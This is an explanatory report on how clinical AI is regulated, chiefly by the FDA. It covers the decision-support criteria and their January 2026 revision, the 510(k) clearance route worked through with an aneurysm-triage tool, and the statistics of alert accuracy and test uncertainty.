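# The regulation of AI in medicine and what a substantive framework requires

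## Clinical AI and the bodies that regulate it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning (which learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules) to help diagnose, treat or advise patients, or to handle their medical records. Its uses range from sorting scans for radiologists to talking with patients at home with no clinician involved. No single US statute or agency covers that whole range. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, while other federal agencies, state boards, private accreditors and the courts share responsibility for the rest. Several of these bodies may oversee one tool while almost none oversee another that uses much the same technology.

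### Kinds of tool

Image analysis is the most established kind of clinical AI. A typical product, uAI Easy Triage ICH, checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. It sends its notification in about 41 seconds on average, according to *uAI Easy Triage ICH*, Innolitics' digest of the product's FDA clearance. Imaging accounts for most of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's public list as of September 2026, and none of the listed devices is built on generative AI (models that produce new text or images), according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

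A risk score uses the electronic health record instead of an image. The software calculates a patient's chance of some event in the next hours or days from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries as staff record them. A familiar example is the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital record systems, supplies a model that scores patients for sepsis.

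AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the clinical note for the clinician to correct and sign. Related products draft replies to patients' messages or answer a clinician's typed questions. They run on large language models, and their errors differ from those of a risk score because a draft may fluently describe a symptom nobody mentioned. They also make it harder to separate office work from medicine. The same scribe may write the note, prepare the bill and suggest a diagnosis, as Angus, Khera and colleagues point out in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a 2025 report from a summit that the medical journal JAMA convened.

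Consumer chatbots reach patients directly. A person might use one for mental-health support without any clinician or hospital knowing, so nobody in the health system can catch bad advice.

A few systems act without a clinician. Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, can examine photographs of the eye and give a result without a specialist reading them. Software that renews prescriptions goes further, because its output is a treatment.

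### Who controls what

The FDA regulates medical devices, a legal category that covers technology its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whether a doctor or a patient uses it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed the category to exclude scheduling software, general wellness products and some tools that advise clinicians. The agency's authority is over the product, so it can make a company produce evidence about a device before selling it but has little say over what a hospital does with the device afterwards.

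The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but the large vendors seek it because Medicare's payment rules favor hospitals that use certified systems. ONC can attach conditions to certification that cover the AI in these systems.

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, has no general mandate to judge software, but its spending gives it influence over how software is used. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, decides which services to pay for, sets conditions that hospitals must meet to receive payment, and issues rules on how the insurers it regulates may use software when they approve or deny care. Clinical AI has become a top strategic priority for CMS, as Landi reported in *At CTA event, federal health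 officials outline AI ambitions* (2026).

State licensing boards grant and withdraw the right to practice medicine, nursing or pharmacy. Because they license people and not software, there is a gap in oversight wherever a system acts by itself. Accreditors are private bodies, chiefly the Joint Commission, that inspect hospitals against their own standards. Medicare accepts their approval as evidence that a hospital meets the program's conditions, so these private standards can have real financial consequences for hospitals.

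Courts become involved after a patient has been harmed. A judge or jury decides whether the clinician met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done, and whether a hospital or manufacturer is also liable. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organization, published a brief that divides responsibility among physicians, AI developers and health care organizations, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief is not binding on courts, and doctors have a financial interest in sharing liability.

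Consumer products that the FDA does not regulate fall mostly to the Federal Trade Commission. Angus and colleagues describe its concerns as privacy, data security and deceptive claims, but a health chatbot can hurt people in many other ways.

The European Union regulates clinical AI under both its medical device law and the AI Act, a general law on AI. For high-risk systems, the Act requires documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Global Health Hub Germany (2026) warns that compliance does not ensure that a system performs equally well across populations, or that patients know AI played a part in their care. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates both medicines and devices. Whether it treats an AI scribe as a device depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose.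 A tool that only transcribes or summarizes a conversation, or drafts letters, for a clinician to review can fall outside device law, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

### How often an alert is right

Regulators and hospitals judge most alerting tools by sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Neither measures how likely an alert is to be correct, which is what a nurse wants to know when one appears. Positive predictive value, the share of the tool's alerts that are correct, measures this.

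It depends heavily on how common the condition is. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 2%, or 20, have the condition, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. Of the other 980 patients it correctly ignores 882 and wrongly flags 98. Staff therefore see 116 alerts, of which 18 are correct, and 18 divided by 116 is about 16%. Put generally, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition:

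positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

On a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, the proportion of the same tool's alerts that are correct rises to 69%, with no change to the software. At 2% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would raise that proportion only to 17%, whereas 99% specificity would raise it to 65%. Specificity has more effect when a condition is rare because false alarms come from the large healthy majority.

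Scaida BrainCT-ICH, another tool that flags bleeding on head scans, has a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7%, as Hall (2025) reported when the FDA cleared it. If 2% of a hospital's scans show a bleed, about 14% of its alerts would be correct; at 10%, about 46% would be. uAI Easy Triage ICH has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 95%, so about 27% and 67% of its alerts would be correct at the same two rates. A low share of correct alerts is not always a serious problem. A false flag on a scan that a radiologist was going to read anyway does little harm, whereas a false sepsis alert interrupts a nurse and may lead to antibiotics the patient does not need.

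This arithmetic has caused the most trouble in predicting sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested a new sepsis model on patients as they received care at four large US health systems. According to a summary on the research site Synapse, the model was better at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, but its positive predictive value stayed low, staff had to handle many alerts, and results varied considerably between institutions. Epic told TechTarget that its current sepsis model had passed an independent validation at four health systems, apparently the same study, and that hospitals can now adapt the model to their own patients.

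The tool's sensitivity and specificity also depend on its threshold, the score at which it raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms. A single pair of sensitivity and specificity figures therefore describes the tool at one threshold, on one group of patients.

Even a well-chosen setting can become unsuitable because of drift, a change in a model's performance as patients, equipment or practice change, even if the model does not. For example, if a hospital used to order a blood test only for the very sick and now orders it for nearly everyone, the test no longer means what it did in the data used to train the model. In a comment accompanying the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the chief executive of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in the UK's National Health Service, says that performance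 can change once systems are in routine use. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is not in dispute.

The last source of error is how clinicians respond to the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Conversely, staff who get frequent false alarms learn to dismiss warnings, including true ones. Both problems can occur in one hospital at the same time, with different tools or on different wards, and testing the software alone reveals neither.

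### Telling a requirement from a principle

People who work on the rules for clinical AI often complain that AI policy is shallow. "Too often, AI policy seems to be aspirational, talking about overarching principles," says Bicknell, a life-sciences lawyer at the UK firm Gowling WLG. The complaint is hard to prove or refute when put that way.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available count, identifying 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems published since 2014. Seventeen of the 19 included ethical principles or values, and 17 of the 19 scored 3 or less out of 7 on implementability, which covers feasibility, barriers and the resources an organization would need. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance had the highest overall score but got a 2 on implementability. Fourteen frameworks advised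 organizations to start by identifying the problem the AI should solve, but none offered a tool for doing so.

That is decent evidence, but it has limits. The reviewers adapted the scoring instrument themselves, and it rates what a document contains, not whether a hospital managed to use it. More importantly, they included only documents labeled as AI governance in health systems. This mostly excluded device law, Medicare's conditions and court decisions, so the finding applies to the advisory literature and does not show whether binding rules do any better.

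Liu, Chen and Ko, who work at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, list in *From principles to practice* (2026) decisions that a hospital can leave unsettled while sincerely endorsing transparency and human oversight, such as when to suppress a prediction because data are incomplete and when a clinician must confirm or override an output. Their own tool for predicting dangerous drops in blood pressure during dialysis shows the level of detail they have in mind. For adults on maintenance dialysis, it predicts whether systolic pressure will fall below 90 mmHg in the next 60 minutes, and it updates the estimate every 15 minutes. At the alert threshold of 0.35511, sensitivity and specificity were both 0.858 in testing. Even so, the same hospital has used a generative AI tool on dialysis rounds since April 2024 without prospective clinical validation.

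Six questions make the complaint testable. Who must act, on what data, against what threshold, by when, reporting to whom, and with what consequence for failure? The test is this reference's own; no regulator uses it. Consider the principle that hospitals should monitor their AI tools. It half-answers the first question and none of the others. For a sepsis alert, a requirement might look like this (the numbers are invented):

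| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The hospital's chief quality officer |
| On what data? | All adult admissions in the past three months, with alerts matched to confirmed sepsis |
| Against what threshold? | Sensitivity of at least 80%, and at least one alert in eight correct |
| By when? | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Reporting to whom? | The hospital's safety committee and the vendor |
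| With what consequence? | The hospital switches the alert off until a retest succeeds |

The test measures only specificity. A rule can be specific on all six questions and still set a foolish threshold or require resources that the people it binds lack. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review of US regulation, describes oversight capacity as concentrated in a few well-resourced institutions, with most hospitals lacking the infrastructure. A vague rule can still have legal consequences. The standard of care doesn't specify data or a threshold in advance, but a doctor who falls short of it can lose a lawsuit.

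There is a serious case for keeping rules broad. The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI argued that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach" can stifle innovation and slow adoption, and it chose to regulate by context of use instead of by technology. Bicknell, though impatient with aspirational policy, thinks the UK's reliance on existing regulators has let it keep pace without waiting for Parliament. The arithmetic above also supports broad rules. If a national rule required half of all alerts to be correct, a hospital with many sepsis cases could meet it easily, while one with few cases could not meet it using the same software. According to TechTarget, researchers who pooled studies of Epic's prediction tools concluded that hospitals must tailor models and alert thresholds to their own patients.

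Local variation is a stronger argument against writing a single threshold into law than against having thresholds at all. A rule can pass the test by requiring each hospital to set its own threshold, write it down and answer for missing it. The US National Academies propose a similar model, which they call tight-loose-tight, in their AI Code of Conduct for health. It starts with shared requirements, allows local adaptation, and then standardizes again at the end.

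The argument from speed is strongest against statutes, which take years to amend. Johan Ordish, then head of software and AI at the MHRA, said in 2022 that AI "moves too fast" for legislation, according to Citeline's *MHRA Says UK Approach To AI Regulation ‘Legislatively Light’, Unlike EU Proposals*. But his alternative was extensive guidance, which can be as detailed as its writers want. Guidance usually lacks an answer to the sixth question, because a company that ignores it may face no penalty. In September 2026 the independent commission that the MHRA set up to review its rules recommended fines for manufacturers that fail to comply with legal requirements, HTN reported.

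## Which clinical software counts as a medical device

The FDA's authority over software depends on whether the software is a medical device. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines devices to include products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Whether a product is a device therefore depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients that the maker claims for it. A step counter sold as a fitness aid is not a device, but the same counter sold to detect heart failure is.

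The Cures Act excluded administrative software, wellness products and some tools that advise clinicians from the definition of a medical device. It also excluded electronic patient records and tools that store, transfer or display data, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a slide presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Tools that transcribe clinical notes usually fall outside the definition too, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. Software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations is called clinical decision support.

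Decision support software is hard to classify because it contributes to medical decisions. Congress excluded it from the definition of a medical device only if it meets all four of the law's criteria. A company that concludes its software qualifies for the exclusion does not have to tell the FDA, so there is no public list of such products. According to FDA's earlier guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), Congress also let the health secretary bring an excluded product back under the definition by order, after public notice and comment, on finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

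### The four criteria

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria. Guidance does not bind companies, but they follow it because it shows when the agency is likely to object.

A product fails **Criterion 1** if it acquires, processes or analyzes a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. Software that checks head scans for bleeding is therefore always a device, however its output is worded. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose.

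"Pattern" is harder to define. It means repeated measurements, so one laboratory glucose result is not a pattern, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is. The FDA admits there is a continuum between the two, and its examples do not mark a clear boundary. Software may interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry, but several readings of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) over 24 hours are a pattern. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings are also a pattern, even when the software takes them from the health record.

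**Criterion 2** requires the software to work with medical information about the patient or general medical information, such as clinical guidelines and published studies. In 2022 the FDA limited patient information to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Since 2026 it has also accepted less familiar information if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. This could affect language models, because the FDA treats a tool as a device if it drafts a diagnostic recommendation from information that nobody can trace to such sources.

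**Criterion 3** requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The software can offer a list of options, ranked or not, but it fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or an instruction, or makes any recommendation to a patient or family caregiver.

**Criterion 4** requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and point out missing or unusual data for the individual patient. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

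One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding this criterion can be. A tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, labels it clearly and intends it for non-urgent decisions. The tool is still a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation. Of the four criteria, this one comes closest to a detailed requirement for safe use, but the company itself judges whether its product meets it.

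### What changed in January 2026

The FDA read Criterion 3 strictly in its 2022 guidance. It reasoned that clinicians shown a single answer are more likely to accept it without looking further, especially under time pressure. It therefore weighed automation and urgency as separate factors. Any time-critical alert failed the criterion, as did any risk score or probability for a specific disease. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the main complaint, shared by the current chairman of the Senate health committee, was that these conditions went beyond the statute.

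On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance and removed both factors from Criterion 3. It still considers automation bias under Criterion 4, and Faruq and Deoras confirm that urgency still counts there too. The agency reissued the new guidance on January 29 to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions.

The larger change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Such software still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. Enforcement discretion is a regulator's stated choice not to enforce rules that legally apply. The product is still legally a device, so later FDA leadership could resume enforcement without an act of Congress. The agency has not defined "clinically appropriate" or specified who decides whether only one option qualifies.

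In its examples, the FDA extends enforcement discretion to a score for a patient's risk of future heart disease, but not to the same score for the next 24 hours. It also extends discretion to an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not to a prediction of death during surgery from near real-time measurements. It treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without giving a time horizon. The FDA sets no cutoff between 24 hours and 90 days for when a prediction stops being urgent, so a company with a seven-day prediction has to guess whether it qualifies for discretion.

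The agency issued the guidance without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for anything beyond a minor policy change. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the document mentions AI only in passing. A day later the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The version of the new guidance reissued on January 29 still cites the withdrawn document as existing policy.

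*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the updates as incremental, while Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the FDA relaxed its oversight significantly (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). Both have a point, because little changed for urgent tools, but many risk scores for less urgent decisions can now be sold without the FDA review they needed on the 2022 reading.

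### One sepsis tool, three outputs

Suppose a hospital tool uses a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results and occasional vital signs to help staff deal with sepsis. Its maker could present the output in three ways.

| Output on the screen | Criteria 1 and 2 (inputs) | Criterion 3 (recommendation) | Criterion 4 (independent review) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "28% chance of sepsis in the next 24 hours" | Pass | Fails: specific diagnostic output | Fails: urgent | Device |
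| A list of tests and treatments to consider | Pass | Passes | Probably fails: urgent | Probably a device |
| "Start broad-spectrum antibiotics now" | Pass | Fails: instruction | Fails: urgent | Device |

A predicted probability of sepsis within 24 hours would have failed Criterion 3 in 2022 and still does. The FDA now overlooks that failure for a long-range heart risk score, but only because the score meets the other three criteria. The sepsis prediction does not meet all three. The agency's list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician.

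The list meets Criterion 3 but still fails Criterion 4. The FDA gives no example of a sepsis tool that only lists options, so the result in the table is an inference from its position on urgent decisions. If the maker intended the list for planning care after a patient has recovered, it could meet all four criteria, in which case the software would not be a device.

The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion over some software that gives a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The sepsis tool also gives a single instruction, but its instruction is urgent. Deleting "now" from the screen would not change that if the maker still intends the tool for emergencies.

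All three versions meet the first two criteria only because the vital signs are taken occasionally. With hourly readings, the tool would be analyzing a pattern and would count as a medical device whatever its output.

### Chatbots, wellness products and hospital software

The decision-support exclusion covers only software for professionals. The FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device, and its examples include a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take. A chatbot sold to help people treat their own illnesses would be a device on that reading. The status of a general-purpose chatbot is less clear, because its maker may claim no medical purpose even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

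The FDA also declines to enforce device rules against some low-risk patient software. That helps explain why *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, published in 2024, describes tools that advise patients based on the symptoms they report as unregulated by the FDA. How to assess devices built on generative AI is still an open question, and the FDA published a discussion paper on it in August 2026.

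The FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products on January 6, 2026. The new version replaced one from 2019 and kept the policy of leaving low-risk products alone, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). Companies can lose that protection through their marketing or design. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* (2026) lists several triggers, including references to disease, time-critical uses and reliance on unvalidated data. An app that encourages walking is protected, but one that monitors a wearable's signals for a heart attack is a device.

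The four criteria depend on what the software does and for whom, not on who wrote it, so a hospital's own sepsis alert fails them just as a vendor's does. It is less clear whether the hospital must then seek FDA clearance, because that requirement applies to products entering commercial distribution, and a hospital may never sell a model it runs on its own patients.

In a 2026 opinion piece in JAMA Health Forum, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed that Congress create a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centers both develop and use. The models would still be regulated but would not count as commercial devices, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. All three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

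This is attractive because a team that builds a model and also treats the patients the model scores can compare predictions with outcomes and correct mistakes quickly, whereas device law mostly assumes a finished product sold to others. University hospitals have asked for something similar. UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) asks the health department for sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. In UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, AI leaders at two large health systems ask for simpler device rules.

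The plan still faces serious objections. A false reassurance harms a patient just as much when a university wrote the software, and a hospital that builds a model has a stake in finding that it works. The plan would also do little for most hospitals, which do not develop models. And a third legal category creates a new boundary to dispute. If an academic center shares its model with an affiliated community hospital, or licenses it to a startup, someone has to decide when it becomes a commercial device.

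### Do companies remove useful features?

Critics of the 2022 guidance argue that it made products worse. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, writes in *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that developers avoid showing specific probabilities, and cites "a 2025 JAMA Health Forum study" as proof. The article that fits this description is an opinion piece, Gottlieb's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). Gottlieb asserts that many developers of health-record systems limited their features to avoid FDA review. He knows the agency well, but he is also a partner in a venture capital firm and sits on the board of Tempus AI, as Healthcare Dive reported.

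Reason adds that weakened tools save clinicians under 15% of their time instead of 35%, but gives no source for either figure. Its main example does not fit the guidance it criticizes. Reason describes a sepsis tool that avoids ranking treatments so that it won't count as a device, but the FDA accepted ranked lists in 2022, and the tool would probably have counted as a device anyway because sepsis decisions are urgent.

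The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) offers better support, reporting that some manufacturers avoid medical claims or present their products as wellness tools to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Others dropped promising tools, citing the cost and complexity of getting authorization. Companies certainly had an incentive to avoid device status, since in 2022 the FDA treated a tool as a device if it gave a probability but not if it gave a list of options. None of these sources measures how many companies responded to that incentive or shows that patients fared worse.

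### A narrow definition or a broad one

Congress excluded much decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and supporters of a narrow definition argue that the FDA should not use guidance to bring it back. A February 2026 report from the Senate health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, urges the FDA to stay within clear statutory boundaries, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA Modernization Proposals Target AI, Digital Tools*. Supporters also argue that review costs money, device law makes frequent updates difficult, and small companies can least afford to interpret shifting guidance. Reason would replace the guidance with a binding rule that protects probabilities, ranked recommendations and even urgent sepsis alerts, provided that clinicians keep the authority to review them.

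But when a product falls outside the definition, no federal regulator has to see evidence before it goes on sale. Federal agencies already review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects care, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in JAMA. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA's strict 2022 position followed scrutiny of Epic's sepsis score, which a study had found to predict poorly. A researcher interviewed by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded from the Epic case that good results from a vendor do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) say that the new guidance relaxes requirements for many generative tools that suggest diagnoses, and they call for more safety research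 in response.

The two sides disagree about how well clinicians can check software's recommendations. If a doctor can understand and reject a bad recommendation, FDA review adds cost and little safety. If the doctor tends to accept it, as the FDA fears and as experiments on automation bias have tested, the exclusion depends on a check that may not happen. Urgency is a sensible place to draw the line, because clinicians are least able to review a recommendation when time is short. The current arrangement is weaker for non-urgent decisions, where a company can decide privately that its software is explained well enough to meet Criterion 4, without ever showing its reasoning to the FDA or a hospital. Requiring companies to publish that explanation would cost far less than device review and would let hospitals check the claim on which the exclusion depends.

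## How the FDA clears an AI-enabled device

A company whose software counts as a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The evidence it must provide depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market. Nearly all AI-enabled devices go through the 510(k), the least demanding of the three main routes, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold.

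### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers the lowest-risk products, such as bandages, and most Class I products need no review before sale. Their makers must still follow general controls, which apply to every device and include registration with the FDA, honest labeling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and their makers must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III covers products whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone, such as mechanical heart valves, and new types that the FDA has not yet placed in a lower class.

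Most Class II devices go through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must compare its device to an earlier one, called the predicate. A new type of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker files a De Novo request instead. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a category with its own special controls, and later products can use the first device as a predicate. The category for software that flags urgent scans began this way in 2018, with a tool that looked for suspected strokes. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

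The routes also differ in whether the maker must plan to check the device's performance after sale. The last column of the table follows FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for makers of AI devices.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | Plan to monitor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Class II, with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | Generally not required |
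| De Novo | New type, low or moderate risk | That controls can make this type of device reasonably safe and effective | The FDA may require one for the whole type |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | The FDA may make one a condition of approval |

The FDA authorized 10 AI devices in the first decade after 1995 and 253 in 2024 alone, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. It authorized another 295 in 2025, bringing the total to more than 1,450, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion piece by a company founder. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). When the list had 1,247 entries, 1,195 of them (96%) had come through the 510(k) route and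 the other 52 through De Novo or premarket approval.

The count is approximate. The FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and checking how it classified each device, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The number of authorized devices is also a poor measure of use. The Bipartisan Policy Center cites research on billions of commercial insurance claims from 2018 to June 2023, in which only two AI tools had more than 10,000 claims each. Claims miss tools that hospitals use without billing separately, so actual use was higher, but many authorized products probably have few users.

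### One device from claim to clearance

BriefCase-Triage, from the Israeli company Aidoc, looks for brain aneurysms on CT scans and notifies a specialist when it finds a possible one. An aneurysm is a weak, bulging spot in an artery that can burst. The FDA (2026) cleared a new version on January 27, 2026, and its public file on the device illustrates each step of a 510(k).

The maker first states the intended use, because that determines which comparisons and tests are relevant. Aidoc claims that the software flags suspected aneurysms of 3 mm or larger on adults' contrast-enhanced CT images that include the brain. The flags are meant only to help specialists decide which scans to look at first. Each notification includes a compressed preview image captioned as not for diagnostic use, and the specialist still has to read the full scan. A claim to diagnose aneurysms would have put the product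 in a different category and required different evidence.

Next the maker chooses a predicate. Aidoc chose its own earlier aneurysm tool, which the FDA cleared in March 2022, according to Innolitics. That tool had its own predicate. In principle, such chains lead back either to devices on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress created the modern system of device regulation, or to devices the FDA later placed in a lower class.

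The maker then compares the two products. They must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. An AI device can even be equivalent to one without AI if it meets these conditions. Aidoc's two versions differ in several ways:

- The older version looked for aneurysms above 5 mm, and the new one looks for those of 3 mm or larger.
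- The older version worked on CT angiograms of the head, which are scans timed to show the arteries. The new one accepts any contrast-enhanced CT that includes the brain.
- The new version has three additional operating points, which are alternative thresholds for raising an alert.

The FDA accepted that both versions raise the same question, namely whether the software triages scans accurately.

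Performance testing comes after the comparison. Aidoc ran the software on 544 stored scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists decided which scans showed an aneurysm. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 91.6%, against a goal of 80% for each. The software took an average of 44.8 seconds to send a notification, compared with 252 seconds for the predicate. A retrospective test like this can measure accuracy well, but it cannot show whether patients receive treatment sooner or do better, because the software had no influence on their care.

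The share of a tool's alerts that are correct also depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. The width of the reported confidence intervals implies that roughly 250 of the 544 scans showed an aneurysm. At that rate, about 90% of the tool's alerts would be correct. If 3% of a hospital's scans showed an aneurysm, about 24% of alerts would be correct, by the arithmetic in the first section. Makers have good reason to include many positive cases in a test, since otherwise they would need thousands of scans to measure sensitivity. A hospital should still expect many more false alarms per correct alert than occurred in the study.

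FDA reviewers then examine the file. They can put it on hold while they ask for more information, and they eventually find the device either substantially equivalent or not. Aidoc dated its summary January 24, 2025, about a year before the FDA's decision. A finding of substantial equivalence clears the device but does not approve it, and FDA rules forbid the maker to suggest that the agency has officially approved it. The FDA then publishes the company's summary. A company may instead file a statement promising to supply the information to anyone who asks, which makes the evidence harder to find.

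This process settles the six questions that separate a requirement from a principle. Before selling the product, Aidoc must show the FDA that it meets a goal of 80% on independent scans with an agreed reference answer, and it cannot sell the product if it fails. The threshold is the least convincing part, because an 80% goal allows a tool to miss nearly one aneurysm in five. According to Innolitics, Aidoc's tools for lung clots and bleeding in the brain had the same goal, although the danger of a missed case differs among the three conditions. This suggests that the goal is more a convention than a judgment about each disease.

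### How much a test can prove

Suppose a tool detects 90 of the 100 cases in its test set. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 patients would probably have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed proportion *p*, the number of cases *n*, and *z* = 1.96:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

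With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, this gives (0.919 ± 0.062) ÷ 1.038, or about 83% to 94%. The test therefore supports a claim that sensitivity is above 80%, but not above 85%. With 900 detected out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 88% to 92%.

Small test sets are common enough for this to matter. Aidoc's lung-clot tool had a sensitivity of 90.6%, with an interval of 82.2% to 95.9%, in a study of 184 scans with and without clots. Intervals for subgroups are wider. If 20 of the 100 cases were women over 75 and the tool found 18 of them, the interval for that group would be about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to rule out poor performance. The interval also reflects only chance error. If all the scans came from hospitals with modern scanners, it would not account for the error that appears on older machines.

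A second weakness comes from comparing each device only with the one before it. No study can prove that two products are exactly equal, so a test of equivalence has to allow some margin. If a hypothetical first device had 95% sensitivity and regulators accepted each successor that was no more than three percentage points worse than its predicate, the second device could have 92% sensitivity, the third 89%, and the sixth 80%. Among 1,000 patients with the condition, the first device would miss 50 and the sixth would miss 200, although each maker could truthfully say that its product was about as good as its predicate. With 100 cases per test, the uncertainty in each result would also be larger than the three-point loss at each step.

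Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new device with the first one, or with the best on the market. A fixed performance goal would still allow performance to decline to that goal. The calculation shows what the method permits, and real devices may well improve from one generation to the next. Aidoc's new version sends notifications faster. It also looks for smaller aneurysms, so comparing its sensitivity directly with its predecessor's would be misleading. Makers can also choose their predicates, which adds to the concern. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists both guidance on choosing predicates and guidance on when a 510(k) needs clinical data as still in development.

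### The January 2025 draft guidance

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software on January 7, 2025. The agency recommends what an application should contain, from the device description to cybersecurity tests, and much of the advice concerns weaknesses like those above.

The FDA recommends that makers keep test cases away from the developers and generally take them from different sites than the training cases. It considers a single site usually inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Aidoc's study used six sites, but its test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training data. A model can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners, and testing it on later scans from the same hospital would not reveal that.

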